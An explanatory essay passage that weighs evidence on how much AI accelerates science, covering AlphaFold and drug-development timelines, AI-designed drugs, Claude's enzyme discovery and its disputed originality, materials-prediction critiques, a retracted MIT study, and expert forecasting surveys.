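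In early drug research, Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein and found no shift towards proteins with newly predicted structures. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret. Hill and Stein think the most plausible explanation is that a structure isn't enough, because before a company invests in a protein, someone has to show in cells and animals that it plays a part in a disease. They find this more plausible than the explanation that biologists had already solved the structures that matter for medicine. A US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 human proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. Basic research linking the proteins with newly predicted structures to disease has grown quickly since 2023, so drug research may follow later.

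Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimental structures at a 45 to 49% higher rate than other researchers. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hill and Stein, who looked at the whole field. The total can stay flat if users submit more and everyone else submits less, or if AlphaFold attracts people who were about to become more productive anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers with similar careers, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

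The other effects they found are much smaller. Researchers who built on AlphaFold published 2.5% more papers, and laboratories that did so published 5.1% more. These increases are about the same as for other recent advances in structural biology. Papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, a figure that Google DeepMind (2025) repeats. The Innovation Growth Lab, where the two researchers did the study, nonetheless calls the effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed". The lab discloses that DeepMind supported the study but says it kept full control of the method and the report.

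### From a drug target to an approved drug

Hill and Stein's example is saquinavir, an early HIV drug that went through the same steps as most medicines. Experiments early in the AIDS epidemic showed that HIV couldn't infect cells without a working version of an enzyme called protease, so chemists had a target. Biologists published the enzyme's shape in 1989, and chemists designed molecules that would fit into it and block it. Researchers then had to find out, mostly in animals, how the body handles the drug and whether it is toxic before testing it on patients. The US regulator approved saquinavir in 1995, six years after the enzyme's shape was published. The process usually takes 10 to 15 years, but regulators had created faster procedures for AIDS drugs.

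*How to improve R&D productivity*, a 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly, gives typical figures for each step. The figures start once biologists have chosen a target, so they leave out the years of basic research before that. The last column shows the effect of doing the three discovery steps in a tenth of the time.

| Step | Typical years | Chance of success | Has AI shortened it? | Years with tenfold faster discovery |
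|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% | In some projects | 0.10 |
| Turn the best into drug-like compounds | 1.5 | 75% | In some projects | 0.15 |
| Refine the leading compound | 2.0 | 85% | In some projects | 0.20 |
| Test safety in the laboratory and in animals | 1.0 | 69% | Not clearly | 1.0 |
| Phase 1 trial, mainly of safety | 1.5 | 54% | Not clearly | 1.5 |
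| Phase 2 trial, a first test of whether it works | 2.5 | 34% | Not clearly | 2.5 |
| Phase 3 trial, in many more patients | 2.5 | 70% | Not clearly | 2.5 |
| Regulator's review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | Not clearly | 1.5 |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% | | 9.45 |

Making drug discovery ten times faster would cut total development time by 30%, so drugs would arrive 1.4 times as fast. Even if discovery were instant, the remaining steps would take nine years. Making the whole process ten times faster would mean finishing it in 16 months, less than a typical Phase 2 trial takes on its own.

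If AI started designing drugs ten times faster on the first day of a decade, the first of those drugs would reach patients about nine and a half years later. Almost every drug approved before then would come from projects already under way when the decade began. Amodei's forecast of at least 50 years of medical progress within a decade therefore depends on much shorter trials. If trials and review together took one year, as he thinks possible for drugs that work very well, a new drug would take about two and a half years in total, which is 5.5 times faster than now.

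Companies can test many drugs at once, so a long delay doesn't limit how many eventually arrive. But ten times as many approved drugs would require roughly ten times as many trial patients, unless a larger share of the drugs succeeded. In the table, 12% of the drugs that enter trials win approval, so companies must test between eight and nine, on average, for each approval. If AI chose targets well enough to double the Phase 2 success rate to 68%, companies would get twice as many approved drugs from the same number of candidates. I expect higher success rates to matter more than faster design.

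The number of patients a trial needs also falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many. Companies can then finish recruiting sooner, but they still have to follow patients for a year to learn whether a benefit lasts that long.

### Drugs that AI helped to design

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is one of the most advanced drugs described as AI-designed. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* reports that after 16 weeks, 33.4% of patients on zasocitinib in one large trial and 25.2% in another had completely clear skin, compared with about 1% on a placebo and 3 to 4% on an older pill, apremilast. The drug also beat Sotyktu, a newer competitor, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). Serious adverse events occurred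 in 3% of patients on zasocitinib and less than 1% on placebo (AJMC, 2026). Takeda says the US regulator has accepted its application for priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to AI. Talent500's *Takeda’s AI-Designed Psoriasis Pill Delivers Strong Late-Stage Results* attributes the drug to "artificial intelligence–guided discovery". But its original developer, Nimbus, worked with the software company Schrödinger, whose programs rely heavily on physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind. Biologists had also identified the target without AI, and Sotyktu acts on the same protein. So chemists used computers to find a better molecule for a known target, but this did little to shorten the trials. Phase 3 began in late 2023, so Phase 3 and the review will together take more than three years, compared with four in the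 table. Some of that difference is due to priority review.

Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a better test, because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. Insilico says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a compound ready for safety tests, about a third of the usual time. In a trial published in 2025, 71 patients with a fatal lung disease took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so a larger trial could easily have a different result.

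Other drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment did no better than placebo in 2023, and in 2025 Recursion gave up on a drug for a brain disorder after early signs of benefit didn't last. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) covers results up to the end of 2023. Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had finished Phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, four out of ten succeeded, close to the usual rate.

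This pattern makes sense if AI is good at designing safe molecules with drug-like properties but not yet much better than people at choosing which proteins to target. If both success rates held and the later steps stayed the same, 22% of drugs entering trials would win approval, nearly twice the normal share. But four successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

### AI systems that propose experiments

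Some AI systems now suggest ideas for scientists to test in the laboratory. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in 2025, uses several copies of a language model to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It answered within two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis was the explanation his team had reached after years of work but hadn't yet published. *New Scientist* later reported that a 2023 paper by the team already contained an important part of the answer.

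Even without that paper, comparing two days with several years would be misleading. Penadés's team spent much of its time testing the explanation in experiments. The AI system only had to suggest it, and Penadés could recognise it as correct because of those experiments.

In 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, used an AI system called Robin to look for a treatment for a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed experiments and analysed the results, while people did the lab work. It identified a candidate treatment, ripasudil, an eye drug already used for glaucoma in Japan. The project took about two and a half months. Finding a new use for an existing drug avoids most of the discovery work and some of the safety tests, so AI could bring treatments to patients sooner this way than by designing new molecules. But the evidence from Robin's project comes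 from cells in a dish, and ripasudil would still need trials in patients with the disease.

### The enzyme system that Claude found

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first discovery from a biology laboratory it had set up that spring. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, working with "only high-level direction from our scientists".

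About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found over 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and selected 20 to study further. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent found a row of short DNA repeats next to two genes, one for one of these enzymes and the other for an unknown protein. CRISPR, the bacterial defence behind today's gene editing, has similar repeats. Anthropic named the new system ART.

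Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and nobody yet knows what ART does. Other scientists hadn't reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them. The Indian Express article *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, so the claim of novelty covers the repeats and the extra protein. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in a comment that Anthropic released.

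A University of Copenhagen scientist then questioned whether Claude had made the discovery by itself. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work (Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

The match doesn't prove that Claude used the group's research. Amodei said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, so several groups may have been close to the same idea. But if any of the Copenhagen material reached the agents, through Claude's training or in some other way, then the 21 hours is how long AI took to find something that people had already found.

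Even if Claude worked independently, the 950 agents did less in a day than 950 scientists would have. Hindustan Times reports that the search would have taken an expert weeks or months. If it would have taken three months, or about 500 working hours, the agents used roughly 40 hours of running time for each hour an expert would have needed. Finishing in a day is still a real gain, but finding out what ART does could take much longer, as it did with CRISPR.

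### Predicted and robot-made materials

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, which the company called equivalent to nearly 800 years of knowledge. The company calculated that about 380,000 were stable, meaning they shouldn't break down into other compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. Before a stable crystal becomes useful, someone also has to find a way to make it, measure its properties, and show that it beats the material manufacturers already use. Counting predicted crystals as years of progress leaves out that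 work.

A robotic laboratory in Berkeley, the A-Lab, tried to address the first of these problems. In 2023 its developers reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, working around the clock with AI choosing the recipes. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that the lab hadn't made any new materials. They thought the robot had probably made a known compound in about two thirds of the claimed successes. In the predicted structures, different kinds of atoms lined up in a regular pattern, but in the real samples the atoms had probably mixed at random, as they do in materials that chemists had already described.

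The A-Lab's developers defended it as a demonstration of what a robot can make. The robots worked quickly, and the dispute is mostly about how the software interpreted the X-ray measurements. A laboratory that makes three compounds a day needs equally fast and reliable ways to identify them, or people will have to check a growing backlog of samples.

More recent automated laboratories have done better on narrower goals. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University described one that takes measurements every half second during a chemical reaction, instead of once at the end. In the same time, it collects at least ten times as much data as their earlier system. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. Over six rounds, the combined system tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients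 and cut the cost of making a protein by 40%.

Both laboratories work on reactions that finish quickly and have results a machine can measure. The protein experiment still required 36,000 tests because GPT-5 didn't work out the best mixture by reasoning. The 40% saving is useful but far from a tenfold advance.

### The study that MIT disowned

In late 2024, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which for a few months seemed to be the best evidence that AI speeds up materials research. It described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool for designing materials to one randomly chosen group at a time. Supposedly, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company developed 17% more product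 prototypes.

This kind of experiment could show how easily AI can make up for a shortage of other research inputs. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it, and newspapers reported the results. In early 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research questioned whether the experiment could have happened as described. Acemoglu and Autor took the concerns to MIT, which investigated. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source or reliability of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn.

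The 44% figure should therefore not count as evidence either way. The paper was persuasive partly because its results were detailed and plausible, but outsiders couldn't check them because the paper didn't name the company. Outsiders also have difficulty checking AI companies' figures about their own research. Hill and Stein's results on AlphaFold are less dramatic, but they come from public databases, so other economists can repeat the analysis.

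### Where prediction can replace experiment

AlphaFold was trained on protein structures from decades of laboratory work. At $100,000 each, the 130,000 known structures would have cost about $13 billion. The data were all of the same kind and in the same format, and a protein's sequence largely determines its shape. Few other fields have data like that. A clinical trial takes years to test one drug, and the result depends on the patients as well as the molecule.

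MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI to learn more from data that scientists have already collected. The enzyme search supports this, since the agents noticed the repeats in an existing database, though they needed new experiments to go further.

Better predictions have reduced the number of experiments in drug design but haven't eliminated them. Insilico says it makes and tests 60 to 200 molecules per project, while a conventional project may need thousands. If that comparison is fair, each test has become at least ten times as useful. But this reduction applies to steps that take up a third of the time between choosing a target and approval.

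AI could shorten clinical trials if it found early signs that reliably predict whether a patient will get better. HIV researchers already had such signs when they tested the first protease inhibitors, because they could measure the amount of virus or the number of immune cells in a patient's blood within months instead of waiting to see who survived. Researchers have far fewer such signs for Alzheimer's disease or ageing. AI might suggest a blood test that predicts how patients will do, but researchers would have to follow patients for years to confirm that it works. Trials of every later drug for the disease could then use the test.

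## What surveys and forecasting panels expect

Several organisations have asked experts for forecasts, because what AI has done for science so far can't show what would happen if it could do a researcher's whole job. Most of their questions are about when such AI will arrive, which is a separate matter from how fast technology would advance afterwards. For example, someone could expect human-level AI in 2030 but think that slow experiments would limit progress to twice its old pace.

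### What AI researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has asked directly about technological progress. It surveyed researchers who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals, first in 2016 and again in 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). For the 2023 survey, they e-mailed about 18,500 working addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and got answers from 15%.

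The questions define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to consider what was feasible, regardless of whether anyone had adopted it. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and estimate the chance that the worldwide pace of technological progress would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of it. The median estimate among the 298 people who answered was 20% for within two years of HLMI and 80% for within thirty years.

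A tenfold increase would fit a century of progress into a decade, so this question is very close to the claim. One difference is that the factor of ten is given only as an example, and some people may consider a threefold increase dramatic. The question also has no minimum duration, so a two-year burst would count even though it would bring only twenty years' worth of progress.

| Survey | Respondents | Year by which HLMI has a 50% chance | Dramatic speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years |
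|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 20% | 80% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 20% | 80% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 20% | 80% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years closer, while the medians for what would follow stayed the same. A plausible explanation is that ChatGPT, which came out between the two surveys, gave researchers a reason to expect HLMI sooner but little evidence about how fast laboratories could use it. But people also like to answer in round numbers, so a median of 20% could easily stay the same despite a small change of opinion.

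AI Impacts carried out a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The expected date of HLMI moved earlier again, to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The results that Portfolio highlights concern when HLMI will arrive and how dangerous it could be, so the 2023 answers are still the best guide to what researchers expect to happen to technology afterwards.

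The overall chance of a speed-up after HLMI is the chance of HLMI multiplied by the chance that a speed-up follows it. On the 2023 figures, HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2047 and a speed-up has an 80% chance of following within thirty years, which gives at least a 40% chance of a speed-up by 2077. The same calculation gives at least 10% by 2049. Both results are rough because they combine answers from different people, and those who expect HLMI soon may also expect more from it.

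### Whether the answers fit together

AI Impacts asked another group of respondents to judge the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, better AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback could "cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought there was "about an even chance", defined as 41 to 60%, that the argument was broadly correct.

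Respondents were more sceptical overall than the median suggests. Of the 299 people who answered in 2023, 47% thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely to be correct, and 29% thought it likely or quite likely. The median fell in the middle group because 47% is just short of half, but the margin of error is about six percentage points, so another sample could well have had a median of "unlikely". Averaging the midpoints of the ranges people chose gives about 44%.

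Even 44% looks high next to the answers about HLMI. If the chance of a dramatic speed-up is 20% after two years and 80% after thirty, a straight line between the two gives about 26% after five years, and a curve that rises faster at first gives about 35%. This gap doesn't show that any respondent was inconsistent, because AI Impacts asked each person only one of these questions. The questions also differ. The argument is only that feedback "could" make progress ten times faster, which is easier to accept than a prediction that it will, and the five years in the argument don't have to start when HLMI arrives.

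The wording also leaves unclear which pace the tenfold increase is measured from. If AI had already made progress five times faster before HLMI, a further tenfold increase would mean fifty times the old pace. Someone who expected that earlier speed-up might give a low answer to the two-year question despite believing strongly that AI would speed up progress.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the results, Zvi Mowshowitz believes many respondents weren't thinking clearly. He says that if machines can do everything better than people, technology would obviously advance ten times faster, unless people were wise enough mostly not to use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation gives this view some support. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it matches human research effort. Two years after that point, AI would be doing about 25 times as much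 research as people, and progress would be about nine times faster.

That calculation leaves out slow experiments, and a respondent who considered them could reasonably say 20%. HLMI only has to be feasible, so two years after the first such system there might be few robots and no new laboratories for it to use. Companies would also need time to turn discoveries into products. An answer of 20% is harder to explain if the respondent thought research was limited only by a shortage of researchers.

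AI Impacts also asked how likely it was that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions, or vastly cheaper. The median answers were 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty years. Mowshowitz finds the 10% absurd, because a machine that is better than people at everything is unlikely to be only slightly better. Both medians are lower than the corresponding medians for a dramatic speed-up in technology. Researchers therefore seem to think technology could advance much faster without vastly superhuman AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume this when they count copies of a model with fixed ability.

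Another survey result bears on whether a shortage of researchers limits progress. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen half as much, and less if researchers had put in half the effort. But these changes aren't the same size, because the fall in cost was halved on a logarithmic scale, so computing that became 100 times cheaper would instead have become only ten times cheaper. Some respondents also probably misunderstood the question, since suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%.

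### Forecasts of faster AI progress

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot on whether AI would speed up AI research. It didn't cover technology in general. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests.

The participants forecast effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. The main question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This would be a threefold acceleration. Because growth multiplies, if effective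 compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought companies were unlikely to add chips much faster, and expected any acceleration to come mostly from better ways of improving a model after its initial training.

METR then asked how the forecasts would change if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. METR concludes that such a result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. But the groups had only eight and ten participants, so one or two people can shift a median a lot. AI hadn't met this condition by mid-2026, when reviewers rejected both papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents wrote in six-day projects.

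The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen outside AI. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median was above 18% for each event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that AI progress had accelerated threefold or tenfold, but a gap remained. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters expected technical and physical barriers, or human intervention, to prevent this.

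People who roughly agree about the software feedback loop can still disagree almost completely about its effects. The superforecasters' reasons resemble the argument about slow steps in research and industry. They already accept that AI progress might speed up, so more data on that progress probably won't change their minds by itself.

METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes a threefold acceleration look less remote than it did in 2025. However, METR based its finding on one company's performance at well-specified tasks, while the forecast requires a threefold increase in effective compute that lasts two years.

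### How AI might rank among past technologies

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May 2026. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by how much they change society.

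| Level | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Experts gave AI a 70% chance of ranking at least as high as electricity by 2040, and a 35% chance of ranking higher. The public expected a smaller impact. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11% lowered theirs by more than one level.

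The scale measures impact from any cause, so AI could rank with agriculture by doing most people's jobs, even if invention continued at its usual pace. But a century of progress in a decade would probably include several inventions as important as electricity, and a panellist who expected that by 2040 would presumably choose level 9 or 10. The 35% for those two levels is therefore best read as a rough upper limit on how likely experts think such a decade is by 2040.

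The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that can outperform a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039 and 50% by 2050. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, less than the 35% chance given to AI having a bigger impact than electricity by 2040. Either experts think AI could have such an impact without meeting the definition of AGI, or a confident minority is raising the average, since the 35% is a mean and the AGI figures are medians.

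### Drugs, mathematics and faster research

LEAP's experts disagree about how much AI will contribute to science. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter forecast that AI-discovered drugs will make up 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the least optimistic quarter forecast 10%. The most optimistic quarter also gave an 81% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem (a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million prize) by 2040, while the least optimistic quarter gave a 30% chance.

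Neither forecast measures how fast a field is advancing. If AI helped to discover every new drug but companies still brought the same number to market each year, the share would be 100% and medicine would advance no faster. Solving one mathematical problem would be a great achievement, but mathematicians would need to see many such solutions to conclude that their field had sped up. The drug forecast also depends a good deal on how companies use today's AI, because at the usual pace of 13.5 years from target to approval, most drugs approved in 2040 would have to start development around now.

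A question in LEAP's first survey, in 2025, came closer to asking about the speed of research. Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI "collapses years-long research into days and weeks" and independently develops new cures for cancer. Finishing a three-year project in three weeks would be about fifty times faster, well beyond the tenfold speedup implied by a century of progress in a decade. But the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

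The Forecasting Research Institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that participants had predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality, rather than giving the probability of each scenario.

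For example, one expert might think there is a 24% chance of very fast progress, in which case 80% of the panel would choose "rapid", and that otherwise 5% would. She should then expect 23% of the panel to choose it (0.24 × 80% + 0.76 × 5%). Another expert might be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway. Both give the same answer, but only the first thinks rapid progress might happen. The institute accepted the point about wording, and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

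The same critic thought the choice of scenarios would push answers upwards. In the slow scenario, AI can already do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Forecasters on the site Metaculus didn't expect robots that could do household chores until 2032. With no option for stagnation, people might treat the slow scenario as the least that could happen. One of the report's authors replied that participants only had to choose the closest match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already come true. Measuring how much the choice of scenarios mattered would require giving a different set to a similar group.

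### Forecasts of economic growth

Economists' forecasts of output can't fill the gap, because they depend so heavily on what kind of AI the forecaster assumes. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably do or assist by the average saving on each task. He left out large changes to scientific research, which he thought unlikely to matter much within that time. His estimate therefore applies only if AI doesn't transform research, and we can't use it to estimate how much would change if it did.

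Jones and Tonetti allow for much more capable machines, but the slow and fast versions of their model give very different results. The difference comes mainly from how quickly machines improve, which is what a reader might hope to learn from a forecast.

### How reliable the forecasts are

Small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), and asked others the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close together, but in 2023 they were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. Portfolio gives 2042 and 2098 for the fourth survey, a gap of 56 years.

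Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for dates or probabilities. Respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years when Grace and colleagues named a probability and asked for a date, but within 34 years when they named dates and asked for probabilities. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that combining answers using medians instead of averages also makes a large difference, but reports very low confidence that medians are better.

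These examples are all about dates. AI Impacts has asked about a dramatic speed-up in only one way, so the 20% and 80% figures may have stayed steady more because the question didn't change than because the answers are reliable. A simple test would be to ask half the respondents how many years of progress, at today's pace, they expect in the ten years after HLMI.

The respondents also know more about AI than about what might slow it down, and few have run a clinical trial or built a power station. Only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. People in industry were less likely to take part. Portfolio reports that the fourth survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

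Experts have recently underestimated AI at measurable tasks. In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert forecast that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers expected AI to need 22 years, until 2045, to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Three years after that survey, OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts, many with computer-checked proofs. Journals haven't had time to judge them, but 2045 now looks far too late.

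Researchers' forecasts have erred in both directions. In 2016, AI Impacts asked them when AI would be able to do 18 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a bestselling novel. In the later surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 of these tasks, even though they gave an earlier date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They had apparently been too optimistic about much of what AI would do before HLMI.

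Researchers disagree even about what AI can do now. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. In it, 22% said AGI already exists, and about 26% said AI that improves itself with little human help already exists. The sample is small and the definitions are looser than LEAP's, but forecasts from people who disagree this much about the present are hard to combine.

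Forecasters have underestimated AI's abilities, which is a good reason to expect HLMI earlier than the surveys suggest. It is a weaker reason to expect technological progress to speed up faster afterwards, because that also depends on experiments, factories and regulators. Forecasters can learn from their mistakes about benchmarks within months, but they can't check a forecast about the two years after HLMI until HLMI exists. It would help to ask biologists, chemists and engineers, who know which steps take the time, how much faster their fields would move with unlimited AI researchers, first with no extra equipment and then with ten times as much. Some laboratories could test the answers on a small scale.
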